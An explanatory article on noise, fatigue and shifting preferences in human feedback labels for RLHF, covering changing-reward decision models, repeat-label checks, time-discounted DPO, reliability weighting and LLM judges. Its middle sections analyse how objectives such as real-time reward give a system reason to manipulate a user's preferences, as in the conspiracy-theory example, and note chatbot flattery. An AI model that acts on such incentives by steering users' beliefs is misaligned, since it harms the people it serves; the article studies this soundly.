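A direct test would randomly assign labellers to ordinary conditions or to conditions, such as much shorter sessions, that remove a suspected influence. Both groups would judge the same pairs. Developers would then train a reward model and a language model on each set of labels, using identical settings, and ask new people to compare the two language models without knowing which was which. Since better conditions cost more, a further comparison should spend the same money on extra labels from ordinary conditions. If the errors cancel, the new people should have no clear preference between the finished models.

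A lean might be easier to detect in the trained models than in the labels. An 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 53% in the labels requires about 4,400 independent labels from each condition. If training with λ at 0.1 turns that shift into a 77% share of comforting responses, about 50 responses from each model would be enough. But training runs also differ by chance, so the developers would have to repeat the training several times for each condition before attributing the difference to the labels.

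## Which of a person's changing preferences a label should be compared with

The labeller from earlier prefers the long, accurate answer A when she is rested and the short answer B when she is tired. At the end of her shift, she chooses B. Her label is an error if she still prefers A and was too tired to judge properly, but it is accurate if tiredness changed what she prefers. The recorded data are the same in both cases. An error is a departure from a true value, so we can't call her label an error until we decide which of her preferences is the true one.

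Whether this label is correct depends on which of her preferences we compare it with. As before, her reward gap between A and B is +2 when she is rested and −1 when she is tired.

| Preference taken as the true value | Is her label for B an error? |
|---|---|
| The one she has as she labels | No |
| Her average over time | Yes, if she is tired less than two-thirds of the time |
| The one she had at the start of the shift | Yes |
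| The one she has at the end of the shift | No |
| The one she would have on reflection | Unknown until she reflects |

The choice matters even more once the trained system can change what people prefer.

### A decision process in which the reward function changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extended the Markov decision process to cover this. Their dynamic-reward version keeps the usual states s and actions a, and makes three changes:

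- the person has a cognitive state, θ, which can change
- the transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability of the next state and the next cognitive state together
- each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ

The cognitive state θ covers anything inside the person that affects her evaluation, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The same event can therefore receive a different reward depending on which θ is used to evaluate it, and the system's actions can change θ.

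If one policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, the system can follow it. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous.

The framework doesn't distinguish a tired misjudgment from a changed preference. Carroll and colleagues define R_θ as whatever the best available technique would infer from the person's feedback in state θ. They doubt that every shift should count as a change of reward. For example, someone who refuses a second breakfast right after the first hasn't changed her tastes. But existing techniques don't separate moods and biases from preferences, so our labeller ends up with two reward functions whether tiredness distorted her judgment or changed her preferences.

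### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system repeatedly chooses whether to show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Showing them puts him in an "influenced" state, and doing nothing returns him to his "natural" state. His evaluations are:

| Bob's cognitive state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

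Natural Bob doesn't want this material even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, whereas influenced Bob wants it even if he stops being one.

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system makes ten choices. One objective, real-time reward, scores each choice by Bob's state at that moment. Doing nothing every time earns 10 × 10 = 100. Showing him conspiracy theories every time earns −100 for the first choice, but that choice influences Bob, who then awards 100 for each of the other nine, for a total of 800. To maximize real-time reward, the system should therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and the same is true whenever there are at least three choices.

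Another objective, initial reward, scores everything by the preferences Bob started with. Doing nothing still earns 100, but showing conspiracy theories now earns −1,000, so the system does nothing.

Initial reward looks safer here only because Bob started in his natural state. If the system had started after he was influenced, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories and would draw him back if he lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Maximising initial reward can also push people away from where they started. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. A system that maximises his initial reward makes him a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he becomes.

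Averaging Bob's two reward functions doesn't avoid the problem. With equal weights, doing nothing scores −45 and showing conspiracy theories scores 0. Doing nothing scores higher only if natural Bob's evaluations get more than about 65% of the weight. If we weight each state by how much time Bob spends in it, the system can change the weights by influencing which state he is in.

Even if natural Bob had shown how much he hated the idea by giving a score of −1,000, real-time reward would favour leaving him alone only for up to 12 choices. For 13 or more, it would again favour influencing him. Carroll and colleagues add that influenced Bob could respond by raising his own scores, and neither version would have a reason to stop escalating. Real-time reward also assumes that a point means the same to both versions of Bob, which philosophers and economists dispute.

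### Why recording the cognitive state is not enough

Earlier, the thermostat's reward was unpredictable because nobody recorded the resident's health. Adding θ to the recorded state solves that problem. Bob's four scores never change, so they are a deterministic function of his cognitive state and the system's action.

Carroll and colleagues reply that this doesn't specify what the system should maximise. The obvious reading, scoring each choice by the θ Bob has at the time, is real-time reward, under which the best policy is to influence him. Any other reading requires somebody to decide which θ counts. Carroll and colleagues also prove that once somebody has chosen a rule for scoring whole histories, the problem can always be rewritten as an ordinary decision process with one fixed reward function. The proof adds the full history to the state and gives the entire score as reward at the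 end, so the fixed function depends on the rule already chosen.

The same applies to a reward model. Suppose a developer records how tired each labeller is and gives this to the model as an input. The model could then predict both the rested and the tired labels correctly. But to score a new response, the developer has to enter some level of tiredness. If he enters "rested", he has decided that the rested preference is the one that counts, because the labels don't determine which one does.

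Designers can't choose which preferences to use from the numbers alone either. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. When she is tired she doesn't want nudges, but when she is energised she wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she is tired. Her scores are identical to Bob's, with "tired" in place of "natural" and "energised" in place of "influenced". Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but wouldn't want the system to influence Bob, and a rule that uses only the scores and transitions can't treat the two cases differently. A fuller description might distinguish them, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could collect everything relevant in practice.

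### Eight objectives and their weaknesses

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The third column shows what each recommends if Bob starts in his natural state.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | For Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Influence him | Favours making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Influence him | Ignores every earlier objection |
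| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leave him alone | Can lock in the starting preference |
| Natural shifts | The person as she would have become without the system | Leave him alone | Still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how she changes | Leave him alone | Rules out helpful influence too |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring later steps | Leave him alone | Misses delayed harm, such as lost trust after clickbait |
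| Privileged reward | One cognitive state chosen by the designer | Depends on the state chosen | Somebody has to know which state is right |
| ParetoUD | Every cognitive state the person could reach | Leave him alone | One objecting state can block any action |

ParetoUD, short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability, is their own proposal. The system may act only if the result scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could have. This protects Bob, but it also stops the system from ever nudging Diana.

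They conclude that each objective either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical, though they acknowledge that "undesirable" is partly their own judgment. Their tiny examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in a real system.

Ordinary RLHF resembles more than one of these objectives. Carroll and colleagues compare it to final reward, because labellers judge a response after reading it, when flattery or a confident tone may already have swayed them. They also compare it to initial reward when the reward model is trained first and optimised later, because the system continues to serve the preferences people had when they gave the labels.

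In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) build on this work and agree that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. They would instead have a system maximise its estimate of a person's well-being, within limits on how it may change her. Under one limit, reflective endorsement, she should not look back from her final preferences and wish that events had taken some other readily available course. Influenced Bob would pass this test because he is happy with what happened, so the other limits, such as those on manipulation, would have to protect him. The proposal is still a sketch, and somebody would have to decide how much influence each limit allows.

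### The case for a stable target in short tasks

Bob's problem may not seem to apply to a labeller who spends an afternoon comparing two summaries. Nobody is trying to change her preferences, and she will be rested again tomorrow. If she chose summary B when tired, she would probably disown that label once rested. Her preference at the start of the shift, her average preference over the week and her preference on reflection would all favour summary A. When those three agree, it makes little difference which one a developer compares the label with, and it is reasonable to assume a stable target.

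Some critics of preference-based training give a different reason to expect a stable target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social role, such as that of a general assistant, and that the people affected have agreed on. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) summarises their view of labels: a labeller judges whether a response is good of its kind, rather than reporting what she or the eventual user wants. If the guidelines put accuracy above brevity, a label favouring a shorter but less accurate response is an error, even if she sincerely preferred that response at the time. This approach works well for arithmetic or safety rules but helps less with tone or humour, where guidelines often leave the choice to her taste.

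People would plausibly disown answers they gave while tired, but the closest evidence concerns inconsistent choices between lotteries, not tiredness. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which rules of rational choice they wanted to follow, then gave them choices that might break those rules. People whose choices broke a rule they wanted to follow could reconsider, and many changed their choices to fit the rule. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2023) gives figures for an experiment of this kind. Of the people with inconsistent answers, 47% revised the choice and 13% revised their wish to follow the rule.

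Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that this design had made the rules look too attractive, partly by presenting them alongside nonsensical ones. They dropped the nonsensical rules, used more neutral language and let people revisit all their choices. Only 30% of the violations they could clearly interpret were mistakes. About 70% were intentional, meaning that people kept the choice and did not endorse the rule at the end.

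One of their lottery pairs shows why somebody might stand by an inconsistent choice. Both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30, but the first also offers a 42% chance of €9, while the second offers only a 38% chance. Judged by these odds alone, the first is better. However, a single random number decides both outcomes, and whenever the second lottery pays €30, the first pays nothing. A person who would bitterly regret missing the €30 might deliberately choose the second.

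Significantly more people broke each rule on purpose than by mistake, except for the rule against choosing plainly worse odds. A labeller may similarly disown a label if sheChose a wrong sum, but defend it if she chose a shorter answer. The assumption that she would disown the labels she gave when tired is therefore safest where the responses differ in correctness.

### What reflection can settle

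Reflection can mean several things, so asking the labeller to reconsider may not settle which of her preferences a label should be compared with. Her ideal reflective preferences are those she would have if she knew all the facts and judged them calmly and impartially. Carroll and colleagues point out that nobody can reach this state, and that one philosopher who described such an ideal observer required it to be omniscient.

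In practice, reflection means giving people time and prompting them to think. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites consumer research in which prompting people to consider trade-offs made their stated preferences more stable. But if people construct some preferences when asked, the prompt may have helped to create the stable answer. In the earlier experiment, most people failed to object when a response they had rejected was presented to them as their own choice, so a labeller asked whether she stands by a label might defend whatever she is shown.

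*Compass* (2026), a study of social media feeds, notes that reflective preferences also change over time. And somebody has to decide what counts as good reflection. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) argues that any definition of idealised preferences depends on meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Our labeller might want her long-term goals to override her passing moods, or she might distrust rules that ignore how she feels. These meta-preferences would lead to different reflective preferences, so reflection can narrow the set of preferences to compare her label with, but not to a single one.

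### Judgments that change over days

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied a task in which the right target is much less obvious. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Eight features described each patient, such as the years of life a transplant would add and the number of dependent children. Each session had 60 pairs, six of which appeared twice in every session. The analysis covered 404 people who completed three to five sessions within two weeks.

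On average, people gave an answer other than their usual one 6% to 20% of the time when a pair was repeated, and did so more often on harder pairs. At 20%, two answers from the same person to the same pair would match about 68% of the time, the same rate as in the memory study of chatbot preferences.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a model to each person's choices in each session. Among the 196 people who answered repeated pairs most consistently, choices tended to depend on fewer features in later sessions. These people may have been getting tired and ignoring information to save effort, in which case their earlier answers are the better ones to compare a label with. Or they may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. The choices fit both explanations, so Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons.

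The changes also made people harder to predict. For the 153 participants with both unsteady answers and unsteady fitted models, one type of model trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than for the steadiest group. Random answers alone could explain much of that difference. But in three of four tests, errors also increased with the time since the model was trained. A constant rate of random answers wouldn't cause that increase, so either the participants' preferences were drifting or they were becoming more careless.

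Sometimes a later judgment is better because the person has learned something. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated chatbot conversations soon after they happened and again about 44 hours later, when a related email suggested they might have acted on the advice. Of the 71 conversations with both ratings, trust fell in 32 and rose in 8. The evidence for a general fall is weak (p = 0.045, with five qualities tested and only eight people), but the interviews help explain individual changes. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that it had been repealed. Her first rating was based on a factual mistake, so it would be odd to train a model on it.

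Another participant said the repeated surveys had made her notice how readily the chatbot agreed with her, and she became more sceptical of its praise. She may have seen through flattery that had fooled her before, or the surveys may have made her suspicious. The researchers' system keeps both ratings and doesn't mark either as correct. A developer can look up the repealed policy, but has no similar way to check which of her two attitudes to praise a model should learn from.

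## Ways to measure and correct for changes in the labeller

A developer whose target is what labellers prefer when they are rested and paying attention has to measure how far the labels depart from it, then collect better labels or allow for the departures in training. Most corrections need information that can't be recovered later, such as who gave a label and when, so the developer has to plan for them before labelling begins.

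### Repeating some of the pairs

The simplest check is to show each labeller some pairs twice without telling her. *How Humans Help LLMs* works out how much this can reveal. In its model, a labeller judges a fraction η of the pairs carefully and guesses on the rest. If her careful judgments match on a repeat with probability 1 − δ/2, her overall agreement with herself is

agreement = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

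The developer can estimate η from this without a correct answer for any pair. Usually an expert checks a sample of the labels instead, but a careful labeller may disagree with the expert because their preferences differ. In the paper's calculations, an expert would have to check between 100 and 500 labels per person to separate careful labellers from careless ones on three of four preference datasets, even on optimistic assumptions.

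The advantage of repeats depends on δ being small. If careful labellers always repeated their choices, 29 repeats would be enough to catch someone who guesses on a fifth of the pairs, since she would repeat all 29 choices only about 5% of the time. But participants in the memory study repeated 68% of their choices. If that is normal for careful people, the same guesser would repeat 64.4% of hers, and it would take about 1,000 repeats to tell her from a careful labeller. Repeats are therefore better for measuring the consistency of a whole project than for catching one careless person.

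To estimate an agreement rate p to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, the number of repeats needed is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.05²

| Expected agreement | Repeats for ±10 points | Repeats for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97 | 385 |
| 68% | 84 | 335 |
| 80% | 62 | 246 |
| 90% | 35 | 139 |

A project with 30,000 labels could reach the five-point margin by repeating 335 pairs, just over 1% of its total. But the formula assumes that the repeats are independent. If each labeller supplies ten repeats, and results from the same person correlate at 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the project needs about 640 repeats.

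The interval between repeat ratings also matters. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) reports that one person rated some images again after six months, with moderate agreement (a weighted kappa of 0.54). The researchers examined the mismatches and attributed them mostly to the rater's growing sensitivity to errors in how the images represented people. After such a long gap, a low agreement rate mixes changed standards with ordinary noise. Repeating some pairs later in the same session and others weeks afterwards would be more informative. Distinguishing a 77% agreement rate from a 68% rate would take about 380 repeats at each interval.

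Ghafouri and colleagues accept that full checks are expensive and suggest repeating a small subset of items, but they say nobody yet knows how small that subset can be and still improve the data. Screening applicants is not a substitute for these checks, because in the harm ratings they studied, demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in how consistent people were.

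### Other changes to how labels are collected

Lambert describes a typical contract in which a vendor delivers labels in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the customer expects to discard more of the early ones. Developers also prefer labels on responses from their latest model, so both the responses and the labellers may change from week to week. If the labels shift toward shorter answers in week four, either change could be the cause. Including the same few hundred pairs of responses in every batch would separate the two causes, because those responses would stay constant. Different people could judge these pairs each week, so nobody would need to see the same pair twice.

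| Collection method | What it helps with | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| A different random order for each labeller | Stops fatigue from falling mainly on one kind of prompt | Tired labellers may still share a bias |
| Random left and right placement | Balances out a preference for one side | Labels driven by position become random errors |
| Labeller and session identifiers | Separate one person's inconsistency from disagreement between people | They need several labels from each person |
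| Timestamps | Show trends within a session or across weeks | Tiredness and practice grow together |
| A tie or "no preference" option | Keeps some guesses out of the data | People may use it to save effort |
| Breaks and shorter sessions | Reduce fatigue itself | Misread guidelines stay misread |

A developer can randomly assign breaks to test whether they are worth paying for. Detecting a rise in repeat agreement from 68% to 73% would take about 1,300 repeats with breaks and 1,300 without. The developer should also compare how often each group picks the shorter response, since repeat agreement doesn't measure bias towards shorter responses.

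Timestamps can also show how long each choice took. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions, a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a boundary, so she decides faster when one option is much better. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses this to estimate a varied group's average preference from anonymous labels, which is impossible from the choices alone. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times to rank comparisons by strength of preference, without assuming one formula that converts seconds into strength. In both cases, a bored labeller's quick clicks could look like strong preferences. Comparing her times only with others from the same session would remove some of that effect.

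If there is only one tie button, labellers may press it because the responses are equally good, because they can't tell which is better, or because each is better in a different way. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) give the last case its own label, "incomparable", and infer several rewards for each option instead of one. They prove that when there are several objectives, no model that meets their requirements has the simple bowl-shaped loss that makes the Bradley–Terry model easy to fit.

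### Giving old labels less weight

If preferences have changed during a long project, one remedy is to make recent labels count for more. The best-known version modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that needs no separate reward model. DPO takes the earlier formula for the ideal trained model, original probability × e^(r/λ), and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = λ ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + constant

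where π is the new probability of response y to prompt x, π₀ is the original one, and λ is the weight on the KL penalty. The constant is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it drops out of the comparison. Suppose training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B. With λ at 1, the implied reward gap is ln 4, or 1.39, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A will win 80% of the labels. DPO adjusts the language model until such predictions fit the labels.

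Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, let the reward depend on time and try to recover its present value. Their method, non-stationary DPO, multiplies the loss for each label by a factor that shrinks with age:

loss = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) × ln σ(h)

Here t is the time step when the labeller made the choice, T is the present, h is the implied reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses, and σ is the logistic function. The developer sets γ between 0 and 1, and a value of 1 gives ordinary DPO. If γ is 0.95, a label from the latest step has full weight, one from ten steps earlier has 60% of that weight, and one from fifty steps earlier has 8%.

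Suppose everyone's preference reverses for the last 20 steps of a 100-step dataset. Only a fifth of the labels reflect the new preference, so ordinary DPO learns the old one. With discounting at γ = 0.95, the recent labels have 65% of the total weight, so the model learns the new preference. If preferences haven't changed, discounting makes the estimate from all 100 steps only as precise as one from about 39 equally weighted steps.

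Son and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the trained model can fall short of the best one for present preferences. The limit applies to a simplified class of models and depends on how much preferences change in total, which they assume is known. It shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels, compared with four times as many in standard results for a fixed reward.

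They tested the method on Llama 2 with three kinds of artificial drift:

- **Changing opinions.** The labels moved gradually from American survey answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. The new method predicted more than 60% of the final preferences correctly, and ordinary DPO about 55%.
- **A sudden switch between reward models.** One reward model supplied the early labels and another the later ones. If the switch came late and affected most labels, the new method's advantage reached about 20 points.
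- **A gradual shift from helpfulness to safety.** The advantage was more than 10 points.

When the labels didn't drift, the two methods performed equally well. Adding the time step to the prompt made no real difference.

These are good results, but no person's preferences changed in any of the tests. In the experiments on helpfulness and safety, Son and colleagues also calculated γ from the time of the switch, which a developer would not normally know. Their formula gives a γ of about 0.76 for a switch at step 81 and about 0.91 for a switch at step 51.

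The method tracks drift shared across the whole dataset but doesn't correct for one labeller's temporary fatigue. If the time steps are weeks, labels from a labeller's rested mornings and tired afternoons in the same week get the same weight. The method can even increase the effect of fatigue, because if everyone rushes to finish the last batch, those hurried labels get the most weight. Discounting older labels also assumes that the newest preference is the right target, as Son and colleagues openly state.

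*PEARL* (2026) uses selective forgetting to handle drift that affects only some users. In one simulation, 75% of users gradually reversed their preferences over three rounds. The average reward fell sharply under every method, but once preferences had settled, PEARL's rose from 0.589 to 0.641 and finished 3.6 points above that of a simpler method. PEARL requires a record of which user gave each piece of feedback, and a complete reversal is much easier to detect than a small change, such as a labeller becoming slightly impatient.

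Ordinary DPO uses one fixed number, for every label, to describe how closely choices follow the reward gap. *MixDPO* (2026) lets that number vary. This suits a distracted labeller whose choices move towards 50–50, but not one whose preference reverses when she is tired.

### Weighting people by their reliability

Another approach is to trust some labellers more than others. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) assume that each pair has one true label (A, B or a tie) that nobody observes. For each possible true label, they estimate how often a given labeller chooses each answer. They alternate between using these reliability estimates to infer the true labels and using the inferred labels to update the estimates, until neither changes much.

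A labeller's reliability score is her average chance of giving the true answer across the three cases. Someone who answered without looking would score about 0.33. On MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons by 227 people, the mean was 0.646 and most scores lay between 0.5 and 0.8. Many of the very low scores belonged to people who had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate.

The method then gives contested pairs less weight in training. If five equally reliable people split 3–2, the pair gets a weight of 0.51, compared with 0.88 for a unanimous pair. Huang and colleagues added this to DPO and to two of its variants, SimPO and IPO. These are the win rates on MultiPref before and after, on two standard tests (the AlpacaEval figures allow for response length):

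| Training method | Llama 3, AlpacaEval | Llama 3, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.6 → 38.3 | 43.7 → 46.6 | 50.8 → 52.0 | 78.2 → 77.1 |
| SimPO | 60.5 → 63.3 | 36.1 → 37.6 | 73.1 → 80.1 | 82.8 → 85.2 |
| IPO | 42.0 → 42.9 | 51.9 → 53.1 | 54.6 → 55.8 | 81.3 → 80.9 |

Ten of the twelve figures improved, mostly by one to three points. Much of the improvement seems to come from the inferred labels rather than the weights. With Llama 3 and DPO, the inferred labels alone raised the AlpacaEval figure to 37.5. The share of pairs that the method treated as ties rose from 12% to 29%, and Huang and colleagues dropped ties from training, so the model learned from fewer but clearer comparisons.

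Huang and colleagues' baseline reduced each pair to its majority winner, which discards the difference between a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote. A developer could instead train on all five labels separately, without estimating any labeller's reliability. The 3–2 pair would then imply a reward gap of only 0.41. They don't report this comparison, so it is hard to say how much their method improves on this simpler approach.

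A more serious problem is that the reliability score measures agreement with other people, so it can reward a shared bias. Suppose five people label 100 pairs of tax answers. The longer answer is correct in 50 pairs and the shorter one in the other 50. Three people always choose the longer answer, and two experts always choose the correct one. The longer answer wins every pair, 5–0 or 3–2, so the calculation treats it as the true label. The three biased labellers score 100% and the experts score 50%, the same as random guessing. Collecting more pairs of the same kind would only reinforce this result.

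Shared tiredness would have the same effect. If most of a team prefers short answers at the end of a shift, the one person who stays alert will look unreliable. Huang and colleagues say they intend the "true" label only as a summary of conflicting answers, not as an objectively correct one. Such a summary is reasonable when labellers make independent mistakes, but it doesn't protect against mistakes with a common cause.

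*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a test of how well robots suit different people's wishes, avoids part of this problem. Everyone answered the same 20 of its 1,800 scenarios twice, and the researchers weighted each person by how consistently they repeated their own answers, so somebody with unusual but stable preferences keeps full weight. In the tax example, the two experts would score as well as everyone else, but the three people who always choose the longer answer would also get perfect scores. To lower their weight, the developer would still need some pairs with a known correct answer.

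### Keeping only the strong preferences

Developers can also discard labels that are probably unreliable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did this because participants repeated their slight preferences less often than their strong ones. Of 821 usable judgments, including 148 ties, it kept the 291 in which a participant had called one response much better.

Keeping only the "much better" labels raises consistency but removes most of the information about close cases. Suppose a labeller's impression of the reward gap varies around its true value, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and she says "much better" only when the impression exceeds 2 in either direction. The filter keeps 74% of the labels for a pair with a true gap of 3, but only 24% for a pair with a gap of 0.2. The remaining labels also exaggerate the difference. If 70% of all labels for a pair favour A, 81% of the strong ones do, and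 the inferred gap rises from 0.85 to 1.48.

Close cases matter because a good language model mostly produces responses of similar quality, and training requires choosing between them. The memory researchers tested their reward model only on strong preferences, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how well it would predict slight ones. The experiments with simulated labellers and the fifty-person crowd showed that ties and slight preferences are also useful evidence that two rewards are close.

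Huang and colleagues tested a similar filter on MultiPref by removing the labels that people reported being least confident about. For Llama 3 trained with DPO, the Arena-Hard win rate rose from 43.7% to 45.2%. The AlpacaEval win rate rose by half a point with length correction and fell by almost a point without it. The filter may help a little, but it mainly targets random error, since a labeller can be very confident about a biased choice.

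### Letting a model do the labelling

Replacing human labellers with a language model avoids tiredness and boredom, but the model's judgments can be repeatable and still biased. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models. One of them, Qwen 3 8B, had a test–retest reliability of 0.992 but chose the option in the same position in about 69% of comparisons, even though every pair appeared in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a milder bias of the same kind.

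This repeatability arises partly because Norman and colleagues minimised the randomness with which language models normally choose their words. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, found that the randomness setting accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation in a model's repeated scores but hardly affected how harsh each model was. Averaging many scores from the same model therefore gives a more precise mark but doesn't remove the model's bias.

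A valid judge should also change its verdict when the quality of a response changes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, made small edits to responses, some that should affect the verdict and some that shouldn't. Models that were good at ignoring irrelevant edits scored an average of 0.945 for doing so, but only 0.319 for responding to relevant ones. They also found that a simple program that saw only surface features reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons. A model can therefore agree with people fairly often without judging what the developer cares about, and some of the people may not be judging it either.

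In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) propose a test of when a model can stand in for a human labeller. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the model's label, and checks whether agreement within the group falls. The test repeats this on many random samples of items. By default, the model passes if the evidence rules out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%. About 100 items are often enough, and the test doesn't require knowing who gave each label.

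They applied it to 18 models and 20 datasets. With a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 35%. With the best prompt for each combination, 95 passed. Results varied greatly by task, and on some datasets no model passed. On MultiPref, human agreement was 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance. Replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.33, while replacing one with Llama 3.1 8B lowered it to 0.12.

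Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because a model that answers at random can pass when agreement is below 0.1. Most of their preference datasets for generated content had agreement below 0.2. The test also shares a weakness with reliability scores based on agreement. If a team always prefers the longer tax answer, a model with the same habit will always agree with the team. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by people and models limits any test that relies on human labels, although in their simulation of one, worse models still passed less than 5% of the time.

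Models are poor at predicting personal preferences. In the memory study, a model that could read the participants' stored details predicted 59.6% of their strong preferences, close to what it would have scored by always giving the more common answer. It also chose the personalised responses much more often than the participants did.

A model judge can also change. Norman and colleagues ran all their tests within five weeks and warn that companies can update a model behind an online service without announcing it. A developer who relies on such a service needs hidden repeats for the model too. Downloading a model and keeping its weights fixed prevents unannounced updates, but that judge will keep applying the same standards after people's preferences have changed.
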